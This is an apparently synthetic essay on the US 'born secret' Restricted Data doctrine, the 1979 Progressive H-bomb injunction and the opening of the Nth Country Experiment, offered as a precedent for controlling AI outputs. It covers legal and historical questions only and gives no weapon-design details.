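# Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule: the nuclear precedent for withholding dangerous knowledge from AI outputs

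## How American law makes some nuclear information secret from its creation

Restricted Data is the legal category for American nuclear secrets. Congress created it in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and kept it, with some rewording, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which is still in force. It covers information about atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it, even if no official has ever seen it, and even if the person who worked it out never had access to a government document. Lawyers and historians therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". Arvin Quist wrote in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* that the two Acts were the only American statutes that set up a program to restrict the spread of information.

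### Ordinary classification and the nuclear exception

Most American secrets are instead classified by officials whom the president authorizes through an executive order, currently Executive Order 13526. An official who judges that releasing a piece of information would damage national security classifies it as Top Secret, Secret or Confidential. Until then, the information is not classified, however sensitive it is.

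Officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. Under President Carter's 1978 order, they could not classify the product of non-government research that drew on no classified information unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). A separate law, the Invention Secrecy Act, let the government hold up an inventor's patent application. But the classification system did not restrict a private chemist who discovered something useful to an army and did not seek a patent.

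Neither condition applies to Restricted Data. No official has to decide to classify the information, because Congress has already decided for the whole category. It also doesn't matter who owns the information or who produced it. Quist concluded that the government has no power to make information Restricted Data, only to release it.

### Why Congress did this in 1946

The explanation lies in the twelve months after Hiroshima. Richard Hewlett, chief historian of the Department of Energy, told the story in a study that the House Committee on Government Operations printed with its report. The bomb project had been one of the best-kept secrets of the war. Scarcely twenty people had formal access to information from all its parts, and on the day before the attack most Americans had no idea that their government was developing such a weapon. Everything about the project was secret, including the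 fact that there was one. The lawmakers of 1946 thus inherited a body of knowledge that was already secret from end to end, and they had to decide what to let out. (Physicists had begun to hold back their own papers on nuclear fission in 1940, before the Army took any part.)

The public wanted the "secret of the bomb" closely guarded. Scientists who had worked on the project thought this naive. They favored strict international control of the technology, but they protested when the War Department seemed ready to continue wartime restrictions on research in peacetime. Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 20, 1945 leaned toward the scientists' position. Its section on information, titled "Dissemination of Information", would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical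 information. The senators soon abandoned this distinction as unworkable.

Then, in January and February 1946, news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada. Secretary of War Robert Patterson also told the senators that the Espionage Act, the main statute against spying, did not clearly forbid even government employees to pass on military information by word of mouth or in a private letter, unless prosecutors could show subversive intent. He said the Act also did not forbid anyone to communicate militarily valuable information that private persons had discovered themselves. The second gap matters most here because even a strict ordinary secrecy law would have left it open.

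By April, McMahon's committee had renamed the section "Control of Information" and had made every other purpose of the bill subject to the "paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Members of the House wanted stricter controls and proposed the death penalty for willful disclosure with intent to injure the country, a unanimous vote before any information could leave the secret category, and five more years of military control over the whole project. Most of the House amendments failed, usually by small margins, and a motion to send the bill back to committee failed by nine votes. The bill became law on August 1, 1946. It included the death penalty, which Congress did not remove until 1969.

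Quist quotes two early critics who compared the information section to the customs of a tribe that keeps a fearful image of the god of war in a walled temple and forbids even the temple's servants to see the whole image.

### The definition, then and now

The 1946 Act gave control of atomic energy to a five-member civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Commission no longer exists, but the statute still refers to it. Its powers over classification passed to a successor agency in 1975 and to the Department of Energy in 1977. Lawyers cite the Act either by its own section numbers or by its place in Title 42 of the United States Code, so the present definition of Restricted Data can be cited as section 11(y) of the Act or as 42 U.S.C. 2014(y).

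| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act (current) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "all data concerning" | "all data concerning" |
| Weapons | "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" | "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons" |
| Material | "the production of fissionable material" | "the production of special nuclear material" |
| Energy | "the use of fissionable material in the production of power" | "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy" |
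| What falls outside | data the Commission finds publishable "without adversely affecting the common defense and security" | data declassified or removed under section 142, where the test for declassifying is "without undue risk to the common defense and security" |

Congress added the word "design" in 1954 and defined it broadly to include plans and drawings, the information in them, and the research data behind that information. "Special nuclear material" means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 233 or 235, and any other material that the Commission adds to the list. Congress did not define "data", and the word "concerning" does not narrow it. Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data would cover a remark about how a civilian power station uses its fuel.

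The change in the bottom row made the larger practical difference. The 1946 test was severe because almost any release of nuclear information might adversely affect national defense slightly. The "undue risk" test lets officials weigh a risk against a benefit, and Quist reads the change as a deliberate push toward openness. By then, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Eisenhower had offered reactor technology to friendly countries. Congress therefore added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading atomic knowledge, but it kept the principle that nuclear information is secret from its creation.

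### How the rule works

Under the statute, information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is Restricted Data from the moment it is created. Under the Energy Department's rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), new information that fits the definition is treated as Restricted Data provisionally, until the director of the department's Office of Classification decides whether to classify it. *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (10 CFR 1045.70) requires the director to consider, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information, whether it would help a hostile state or a terrorist group build a weapon, and whether publishing it would benefit public discussion. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information. Detailed weapon designs are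 presumed to need secrecy, while basic science and most information on civilian reactors are presumed not to.

These rules don't quite fit the Act. Quist objected to their 1998 version, arguing that no official can "classify" what Congress has already classified. On Quist's account, officials actually check whether new information fits the Act's definition and, if it does, whether they can declassify it at once. The distinction matters because, if the government does nothing, information that fits the Act's definition is secret, while information governed by an executive order is unclassified.

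Section 145 (42 U.S.C. 2165) forbids the Commission to let anyone see Restricted Data until investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the Commission has found that access will not endanger the common defense and security. Contractors and reactor licensees must promise in writing to apply the same rule. Quist points out that, oddly, private discoverers could produce Restricted Data and then lack the clearance to possess it.

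Restricted Data can be published once it is declassified under section 142 (42 U.S.C. 2162), which Congress last amended in 2013. The Commission must "from time to time" determine which data it can publish without undue risk, and must continuously review the whole category. Anyone may write to the Energy Department to propose a declassification. The section provides no other route to publication. Information remains Restricted Data even if a newspaper has printed it or a foreign laboratory has also discovered it, although officials may take either fact into account.

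Some information leaves the Restricted Data category without becoming public. Section 142(d) covers information that relates mainly to the military use of atomic weapons rather than their design. If the Energy and Defense Departments agree that ordinary military security can protect it, they move it into a class called Formerly Restricted Data, which is still secret despite its name. The transfer is meant to let soldiers handle the data with their military clearances instead of special nuclear ones. The two departments must also agree before they publish it, and the president settles any dispute. Since 2013 they have been able to return weapon-design information to the stricter category. Section 142(e) provides a similar transfer for information about other countries' nuclear programs, with the Director of National Intelligence taking the Defense Department's place.

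The criminal provisions include section 224, titled *Communication of Restricted Data* in the U.S. Code, and section 225, titled *Receipt of Restricted Data*. They differ mainly in what a person must intend or have reason to believe for the act to be a crime.

| Section of the Act (42 U.S.C.) | Conduct | Knowledge requirement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224(a) (2274(a)) | Anyone communicates, transmits or discloses Restricted Data | Intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to any foreign nation | Life in prison; fine of $100,000 |
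| 224(b) (2274(b)) | The same | Reason to believe the data will be used for either purpose | Ten years; fine of $50,000 |
| 225 (2275) | Anyone acquires Restricted Data | Intent, as in 224(a) | Life in prison; fine of $100,000 |
| 227 (2277) | A present or former government employee, soldier, contractor or licensee communicates it to an unauthorized person | Knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data and that the recipient is unauthorized | Fine of $12,500 |

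Sections 224 and 225 also cover attempts and conspiracies, and section 226 makes it a crime to tamper with or destroy documents that contain Restricted Data. Prosecutors have ten years to bring charges under sections 224 to 226. Congress raised the fine in section 224(b) from $10,000 to $500,000 in 1999, then retroactively corrected it to $50,000 the next year.

Section 224 applies to anyone who has the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so a person who never signed a secrecy agreement can commit the crime. To be convicted of communicating the data, a person must at least have reason to believe that it "will be utilized" to hurt the United States or help another country. The parallel clause of the Espionage Act requires only reason to believe that the information "could be used" in that way, which on its face is easier to prove. In a 1980 law review article, the legal scholar Mary Cheh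 nonetheless thought the nuclear standard far too easy to meet. Her view is understandable, because the statute's phrase "any foreign nation" includes allies, and almost any real weapon information would be an advantage to some country that lacks it. Someone who only reads the data is much safer, because section 225 requires actual intent.

Finally, section 232 (42 U.S.C. 2280) lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid an act that the Commission believes is about to violate the statute. Such an order against a publisher is a prior restraint, which stops speech before anyone has heard it. Executive orders on classification contain no such power, and the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, treat the two regimes separately. The NRC's *Violations* (1983) provides for injunctions against breaches of the Act, and refers to the executive order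 for the protection of ordinary national security information. Quist knew of only one case in which the government had sued a private party that refused to comply over Restricted Data, the 1979 suit against *The Progressive* magazine.

Section 146(b) bars the Commission from restricting information unless the Act or another law authorizes it. The Commission asked Congress to delete this provision, but Congress declined.

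### Where the phrase came from

Quist noticed that the Act never states that Restricted Data is "classified", and infers that it is from the provisions on declassification, because information must be classified before it can be declassified. Section 142 does use the word "classification" in its heading and mentions "Classification Guides". The phrase "born classified" does not appear in the Act either. Hewlett found that the Commission and its staff almost never used the phrase, though they relied on the idea from 1946 until the agency closed in 1975.

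At first the rule mainly affected the Commission's own files. The Commission had taken over hundreds of thousands of wartime documents, and because the definition covered nearly all of them, staff had to review each one before release. The Commission asked early on whether the rule also bound private citizens, but did not pursue the question. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark advised that there was "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic work, "whether under government sponsorship or otherwise". But he acknowledged difficulties and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission forwarded his letter to the responsible congressional committee, which did nothing. Congress rewrote the whole Act seven years later without adding the words.

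At first this hardly mattered, because through the 1950s every company that worked with Restricted Data had accepted the secrecy rules by signing a government contract or an access agreement. That changed in 1960, when several American firms wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, and might have done so without asking for any government data. The Commission could not simply refuse them, because European companies had done much of the recent research. So in April 1961 it amended its access rules to cover centrifuge work "irrespective of whether" a firm wanted the Commission's data. The amendment made sense only if the firm's own results would be Restricted Data, which the Commission implied but did not state.

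Its staff put the claim in writing in July 1964, in a draft regulation asserting that the definition included information generated by any person, even one who had never taken part in government atomic work. Their only support was the words "all data" and the lack of any sign in the legislative record that Congress had meant to exclude private work. They were also nervous about property rights. Hewlett suspected that this was why the draft used the clumsy label "Non-Part 25 Restricted Data", named after the existing regulation. The staff changed it to "Private Restricted Data" after industry representatives complained.

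The legal basis for the claim has never been very firm. Cheh granted that the definition is broad enough to cover private information, but found considerable evidence elsewhere in the Act and its history that Congress had in mind information held by the government. Cheh also argued that, even if the definition covers private work, the clearance rules do not, and only the criminal provisions apply. Patterson's testimony suggests that Congress did consider private information, since senators were told plainly that private discoveries were a gap in the law. On balance, the text favors the government and the history is mixed. Congress has had many chances since 1947 to settle the matter.

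### One calculation, three authors

Suppose three people make the same calculation about nuclear weapon design, on a point the Energy Department has never declassified. One works at a government weapons laboratory, one is a student using library books, and one is an engineer at a company in another country.

The laboratory employee's result is clearly Restricted Data as soon as it is written down, and the employee may share it only with cleared colleagues who need it for their work. If the employee knowingly sends it to a friend without a clearance, section 227 applies even if nobody meant harm, and the penalty is a fine. If the employee has reason to believe that the friend will pass it to a foreign government for its benefit, section 224(b) applies, and the maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

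The student has signed nothing and seen nothing secret, but under the wording of section 11(y) the result is still Restricted Data, because "all data" has no exception for independent work. Making the calculation is not a crime, since the Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data. The insiders' offense in section 227 does not cover the student's own disclosure either. But the student may not communicate the result with the intent, or the reason to believe, that section 224 describes, and a court could issue an injunction before publication. The regulations add a safeguard that the statute lacks, which is that only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private information as Restricted Data, personally and in writing. The department must then announce the classification in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, though it need not reveal any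 details. No secretary used this procedure until June 2001. The statute and the regulation differ on whether the student's result is secret before the secretary signs. The question would not arise under an executive order, because the order could not classify the student's work.

The Act's text reaches furthest, and is least practical, when applied to the foreign engineer. Section 11(y) is not limited by nationality or place, and the Act's definition of "person" includes corporations and foreign governments. Quist infers from section 142(e) that foreign nuclear information is Restricted Data too, since Congress would not otherwise have needed a procedure for removing it from the category. Under a literal reading, a foreign company that reports the result to its own government has secured an advantage to a foreign nation. But American courts generally presume that a statute does not govern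 conduct abroad unless Congress has made that clear, and the Energy Department's regulation assigns to the secretary only information that persons "in the United States" have generated privately. In practice, the foreign company can publish whatever its own country's law allows. An American who receives the result and passes it on is in the same position as the student.

Congress defined Restricted Data by its subject, without mentioning who or what produces it, so people now ask whether the same approach could govern what AI systems write. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system such as a chatbot. Its developer trains it on a very large body of text and other data, which sets the values of many billions of numbers called weights. Together the weights store the information the model learned, but no single fact has its own location among them, so the developer cannot simply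 delete it. An output is the text, code or other result that the model produces in response to a request. Many developers keep the weights on their own computers and let people use the model over the internet, so they can refuse a request, filter an output or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights instead. Anyone can then run the model on their own machine or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

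## The Progressive case of 1979

In March 1979 a federal judge in Milwaukee barred *The Progressive*, a political monthly based in Madison, Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and said that everything in the article came from unclassified sources. The ban lasted a little over six months, until the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. No other lawsuit has come as close to testing whether the born secret rule can bind a private writer, but this one ended before any appeals court ruled on the question.

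### From a magazine assignment to a restraining order

*The Progressive* had a circulation of about 40,000 and had campaigned against the nuclear arms race for years. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and its managing editor, Sam Day, asked Morland to write about government secrecy. Day thought the mystique around the hydrogen bomb mainly kept the American public out of the debate and did not stop any capable government from building one.

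DeVolpi, Marsh and two colleagues (1981) describe in *Born Secret* how Morland worked. All four were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which the government funds but which does not design weapons. They were not neutral, since Day had asked them to review Morland's draft and they later gave evidence on the magazine's side. Morland had taken only a few science courses in college. He spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and questioning anyone who would talk, including two of the four physicists.

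The draft that Day mailed them in February 1979 contained a couple of ideas that were new to them, along with serious technical errors. They thought any competent physicist who worked on the problem would probably arrive at the same ideas. The draft had none of the quantities a builder would need, and they judged that a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. But they could not tell whether Morland was right, because that required access to secrets.

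Another reviewer, a graduate student, passed a copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens telephoned the magazine and urged the editors not to print it. When they refused, he gave the draft to the Energy Department and told the editors he had done so. The editors then sent the department a copy themselves. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), it arrived on February 27 with a letter from Day asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. Officials could hardly do that without revealing the information they wanted to protect.

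On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The next day an assistant secretary, Duane Sewell, came to see them. Sewell said that parts of the article were Restricted Data and that printing them would break the Atomic Energy Act. He offered to help rewrite those parts so that the rest could appear. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily have found out the country's most important secret. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer announced that the magazine would publish unless the government promptly got a court order.

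The government sued on March 8. The judge in Madison withdrew from the case, which went to Robert Warren in Milwaukee. After hearing both sides on March 9, Warren issued a temporary restraining order, a short ban that keeps matters as they are until a fuller hearing. Knoll, in *Wrestling with Leviathan*, his account in the magazine that November, complained that Warren had not read the manuscript. On March 10 the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, telephoned editors at four large newspapers to calm them and to head off publication elsewhere. When one of them asked whether the concern was the precedent or the article itself, Schlesinger said it was both and that "either would be sufficient."

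The press was slow to take the magazine's side. *The New York Times* called a week or two of restraint on a monthly "a tolerable price", and *The Washington Post* urged the editors to cut the disputed passages voluntarily. Many journalists expected the magazine to lose and set a precedent that would hurt everyone else. Even *Born Classified* (Goodale, 1979), which rejected the government's theory almost entirely, advised against pushing the case to a final decision. James Goodale was a lawyer and an executive of the company that owned the *Times*.

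### What the government had to prove

American courts treat a prior restraint as more serious than punishment for the same words after publication. A publisher who risks prosecution can still publish and then defend the decision to a jury. An injunction prevents publication, so the public cannot judge whether the government was right to fear the words. Courts therefore presume that any prior restraint is unconstitutional, and the government has to overcome that presumption.

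Warren had to satisfy two Supreme Court precedents. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court struck down a state law that allowed judges to shut down scandalous newspapers. In passing, it recognized a few exceptions. For instance, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the number and location of troops in wartime.

In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. It lost by six votes to three. The majority did not agree on a single standard, but lawyers have mostly used the one from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which one colleague joined. Under that standard, a court may forbid publication only if disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.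 Goodale pointed out that Justice William Brennan quoted Stewart's words in a later case and emphasized "surely".

The government had a stronger case for an injunction in 1979 than in 1971, because the Atomic Energy Act provides for injunctions and the Espionage Act does not. Its lawyers also argued that it made no difference that Morland had written the material himself. They said Congress had made such information secret from the moment it was created so that officials could assess it before anyone spread it.

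### A contest of affidavits

Warren read sworn statements from both sides and heard the lawyers' arguments, but no expert took the stand. The American Civil Liberties Union proposed that the court appoint its own panel of experts, but Warren thought this would only add more conflicting opinions.

The magazine printed excerpts from these statements in its May 1979 issue, under the title *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The government's witnesses included the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the heads of both weapons design laboratories. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned of irreparable harm to national security, but relied on the other affidavits for the technical judgment. The affidavit of Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb, carried more weight. He found sizable portions of the article essentially correct, despite a number of errors.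 He did not believe that those ideas had appeared in public, or that scientists outside the weapons program knew them. According to another government affidavit, the existing thermonuclear powers had needed between two and nine years to get from a first fission explosion to a hydrogen bomb, which gives some idea of how much time the article could have saved another country.

For the defense, Theodore Postol of Argonne swore that a physicist could quickly reach Morland's conclusions from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the weapon's inventors. Two physicists from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, Ray Kidder and Hugh DeWitt, also supported the magazine. Kidder had once had extensive responsibility for designing such weapons, so the government could not dismiss his evidence as an outsider's guess. According to one defense affidavit, competent physicists would need only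 hours to reach Morland's conclusions. Five academic physicists signed similar statements, although none of them could legally read the article. The Justice Department had not cleared three of them before the hearing, and the other two refused clearance on principle.

Most of the defense witnesses said that a capable person could work the ideas out, while Bethe and the laboratory directors said that nobody had published them. Both claims could be true. The real disagreement was over how difficult the work would be, and both sides had reason to misjudge it. People who already know the secret may misjudge what an outsider can deduce, a point made in one of the defense affidavits. But Postol had read Morland's draft before showing how to derive its contents from an encyclopedia, and a derivation looks easier to someone who has seen the answer. Morland is perhaps the best evidence that the work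 was not very hard, since he did it in six months with little scientific background, though many interviews with people in the weapons business helped him.

The public could follow only part of this argument. The government put Postol's second affidavit and most of one by Kidder into the court's secret file. The magazine's lawyers needed clearances to read the secret filings and could not tell their clients what was in them. Kidder wrote to Bethe on April 3, 1979, enclosing documents that he thought bore "directly and importantly on the case". The letter, which appears in a collection that Morland (2002) introduced, stayed classified until May 2001.

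### Judge Warren's reasoning

Before ruling on March 26, Warren offered the parties one more way to avoid a ruling, which he took from the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation had told him that a courtroom was a poor place to settle such conflicts and that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, might someday produce them too. Warren proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, who would have ten days to mediate over the specific deletions. He gave the parties until two o'clock to decide. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reported that week that the plea failed. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction that would remain in force until a full trial.

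He did not think the article would let anyone build a bomb, because he accepted that a country would also need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote. But he worried that a medium-sized country that already had the industry might use the article to avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner. He gave the example of a French team in the late 1930s that overlooked a step in its nuclear calculations. The step now seems elementary, but no physicist noticed the mistake for about a year.

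**The compilation argument.** The magazine said that its information was already public. The government replied that individually harmless items can reveal a secret once someone selects the right ones and puts them together. Warren agreed that the author's skill mattered, since Morland had needed to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, ask the right questions and guess well. Goodale's objection, which is hard to answer, was that every invention combines known facts, so a government allowed to suppress combinations could also suppress original thought on the subject.

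Warren did not have to choose between them, because he also found that the article contained concepts that were not public. He explained in June that, in his view, two of the three key concepts might already have been available in March, but the third had not. The ruling therefore rests on the concept that was not public as well as on the assembly of the others. This makes it weaker authority for a pure compilation argument, in which every piece is public, than people who cite it sometimes suppose.

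The third consideration, which may have been the strongest, was Warren's finding that public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which correctly described the type the United States used. An outsider could read all the sources and still not know which to believe. On this view, Morland's article was dangerous because it identified the correct design.

The government relied on section 224(b), which requires "reason to believe" rather than intent. Goodale argued that the word "communicates" in that section does not include publishing. The Espionage Act has similar wording, and the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers litigation had held that Congress deliberately left publication out of it. Warren rejected Goodale's argument in one sentence, saying he was convinced that the nuclear statute covers a magazine.

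Warren found that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, although Knoll had sworn that he was "totally convinced" that the article would benefit the country. Warren evidently took the requirement to concern what the editors should have concluded from the evidence, not what they actually believed. He did not identify that evidence, but his findings record that officials had warned the editors on March 1 and 2. If such a warning is enough, the government can meet the requirement itself by telephoning an author before publication. Congress also required reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" to do harm, while Warren asked whether the data would do harm "if published". His version leaves out the step in which a foreign government obtains the information and uses it.

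Warren held that the case met the standard of "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm", but his own findings make this difficult to accept. He wrote that the article "could possibly" let a country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed, and neither phrase meets Stewart's requirement that harm "surely" result. Harm is also not immediate if it arrives only after a foreign government has spent years building a weapon. Warren avoided this problem by treating the acceleration itself as the harm, which would then be complete on the day of publication. He also compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, on the ground that a nuclear war could begin without warning. The comparison is strained, because troop positions matter for days and help an enemy who is already fighting, whereas this information would help some unnamed country at some unknown date.

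Judge Warren had a stronger argument for distinguishing the case from the Pentagon Papers. Those documents were between three and twenty years old, the government had shown little harm from publication beyond embarrassment, and no statute had authorized an injunction. He added that he would have granted the injunction against The Progressive even without a statute.

Warren seems to have decided the case by comparing the consequences of two possible mistakes, which he called the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, though a later court could correct it, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He thought most judges facing that choice would protect life first.

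Warren's reasoning has some merit, because a judge can lift an injunction but cannot recall a published secret, and courts routinely consider such asymmetries when they decide what to do before a trial. But Warren weighed an almost certain harm against the worst imaginable one without estimating how likely the second was. By that method, the government wins whenever it can describe a large enough catastrophe. The presumption against prior restraint exists partly to prevent this, because no secret can be recovered once it is out, including those in the Pentagon Papers. Warren wrote that only time could show whether the choice was that stark. More than four decades after the article came out, experts still dispute whether any additional country has built a working hydrogen bomb.

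Warren also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details in order to debate nuclear policy. Morland and his editors disagreed, because the article was about secrecy and they wanted to show how little it concealed. But DeVolpi and colleagues, who were friends of theirs, recall that when they first read the draft, they too felt Morland could have made the same case with far less detail.

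### The reports on the library shelf

The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and by June it had much better evidence. Two secret progress reports on weapons development from the 1950s had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's library, for several years according to the defense. The government had declassified them by mistake. Both parties agreed in writing that one of the reports disclosed all three concepts the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. Librarians removed the reports as soon as the government discovered the error.

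Warren's order of June 15, also titled *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), left the injunction in place. He relied on a 1975 appeals court decision that classified information is not in the public domain until the government officially discloses it. Warren held that mistakenly declassifying a report and shelving it in a public library was not an official disclosure, because an accidental release does not bind the government if a further release would endanger national security. He could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read the reports, and he concluded that nobody had shown the injunction to be useless. That put the burden of the uncertainty on the magazine, although the presumption against prior restraint ought to put it on the government.

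The magazine also offered newspaper and magazine articles, including two from the *Milwaukee Sentinel* that spring. Government lawyers called this material "literature of speculation". Warren agreed that it was too vague and hedged to count, and he saw a marked difference between listing many ideas that might matter and specifying the three that did. That distinction reasonably describes what a weapons designer would find useful, but it puts independent authors in a weaker legal position the more confident and accurate they are.

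Knoll explained in June 1979, in remarks recorded by Minnesota's public radio network, that the court's order did not even allow him to say whether one of the newspaper articles was accurate (MPR, 1979). Warren's opinion that month was also secret, and Knoll wrote in November that the defendants still had not been allowed to read it. He also reported that many Justice Department lawyers wanted to drop the suit but that the Energy Department insisted on continuing.

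### The Hansen letter and the end of the case

The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and the Supreme Court both declined to speed up the appeal, so a three-judge panel did not hear it until September 13, in Chicago. The government now argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune* called this argument "particularly disturbing" in an age when public disputes often depend on technical questions. Knoll thought the magazine was about to win and might even get the Act's secrecy provisions struck down.

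Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, ended the case before the courts did. He had run a contest for hydrogen bomb designs based on public information and submitted the entries to the Energy Department for clearance. The first design the department classified would win. Late that summer Hansen wrote to Senator Charles Percy of Illinois, describing what he had deduced without seeing Morland's article and asking why the government had not prosecuted several prominent scientists who, he claimed, had disclosed secrets. He also sent copies to newspapers.

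The Energy Department classified the letter. On September 15 the government obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley that had a copy. The next day the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed the letter with a diagram. The *Chicago Tribune* had already told the government that it intended to publish parts of the letter.

On September 17 the Justice Department announced that it would drop both suits. Its spokesman, Terrence Adamson, said the letter had exposed the three "critical concepts" the government had been trying to protect, according to UPI's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979). Adamson added that the disclosure had injured the United States and that the department was considering criminal charges. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union concluded that "prior restraint doesn't work". At a minimum, an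 injunction against one magazine does not work for long when other people can produce similar material and newspapers will print it.

On September 24, the magazine's lawyers urged the appeals court to rule anyway, arguing that the dispute could easily arise again and that the government could always avoid a ruling by dropping the case before the court decided. The court vacated the injunction on September 28, and the appeal ended without a decision on the legal questions. Morland's article, "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", appeared in the November issue.

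The Energy Department suspected scientists at Argonne and Livermore of helping the authors. According to a September 1979 press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, its officials seemed more interested in finding the leakers than in prosecuting the newspaper in Madison. Officials claimed that Hansen's letter resembled the government's secret briefs, but DeVolpi and Marsh, who had the clearances to compare them, found no similarities. On September 4, 1980, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

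### What the ruling settled

The case settled very little. Warren was a trial judge deciding whether to block publication of an article until trial, so he had to find only that the government was likely to win. No trial followed. Trial court decisions do not bind other courts, and the appeals court vacated this one. *United States v. Progressive Inc*, an entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of the First Amendment, nevertheless describes the opinion as a continuing precedent for judges who face classification questions. That is true only in the sense that another judge may find it persuasive, and there is no other decision on the point.

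Warren also gave little analysis of the question for which people most often cite his opinion. He held that the Act applied to the defendants and that it was neither vague nor too broad. But he quoted the definition of Restricted Data without asking whether Congress had meant "all data" to include what a private person works out alone, and he ignored the doubts that officials and lawyers had raised about this since 1947. So the government kept its reading of the law, with one favorable ruling and no appellate defeat. DeVolpi and colleagues suspected that this was why the government was so willing to withdraw. The columnist Anthony Lewis complained instead that a restraint had actually been in force for six months and that later administrations could point to it.

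### What the lawsuit gave away

The government had to swear in open court that the article was substantially right in order to stop it. The Argonne physicists noticed this in the spring of 1979 and wrote to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They had not been able to tell whether Morland's account was correct, and said nobody else could have learned this from public information. The government's public affidavits had now confirmed it. Glenn's staff eventually sent the letter to the Energy Department for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian* printed the letter anyway, and MTSU counts seven newspapers that published it.

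The litigation itself led to other disclosures. The parties' arguments revealed that the secret consisted of three concepts, and a defense affidavit stated that the basic one took up eleven lines of the manuscript. The dispute over what was public prompted people to search libraries, where they found reports more authoritative than anything Morland had written. By the end, the magazine's lawyers had listed more than twenty-five publications and broadcasts that stated at least one of the concepts.

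DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that without official confirmation the article would have had essentially no value to another country. That probably goes too far, since a foreign weapons program could have tested Morland's ideas by calculation, and even an unconfirmed hint can save time. Still, the government had to choose between letting a correct description into print and confirming, by suing, that it was correct. Officials were still giving such confirmation on the day the government gave up, when UPI quoted administration sources as saying that Hansen's version was "more accurate than the Morland article".

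## People who worked out restricted nuclear information themselves, and how the government responded

The government almost never went to court against people who worked out nuclear information it considered secret. The lawsuit against *The Progressive* was an exception. Officials usually offered a contract, held up a patent, asked the person to stop, or kept quiet.

According to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* in March 1950 to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by Hans Bethe, who was later the government's most important witness against *The Progressive*. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed their printing plates, along with 3,000 copies it had already printed. Bethe had worked on the wartime bomb, so his article was hardly independent work. People without that background came later, first in an experiment that the government ran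 itself.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the government, asked two young physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources. After France became the fourth country to get the bomb in 1960, intelligence analysts worried about an unknown "Nth country" getting it too, and the laboratory named the project after that term. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute at George Washington University, has published the records that the Energy Department has released so far. The main one is the laboratory's final report, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967).

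David Dobson had recently finished a doctorate at Berkeley, and David Pipkorn had one from Illinois. Robert Selden, with a doctorate from Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year for a regular job at the laboratory. Their instructions were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that even a few would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything in the open literature, run calculations on the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information.

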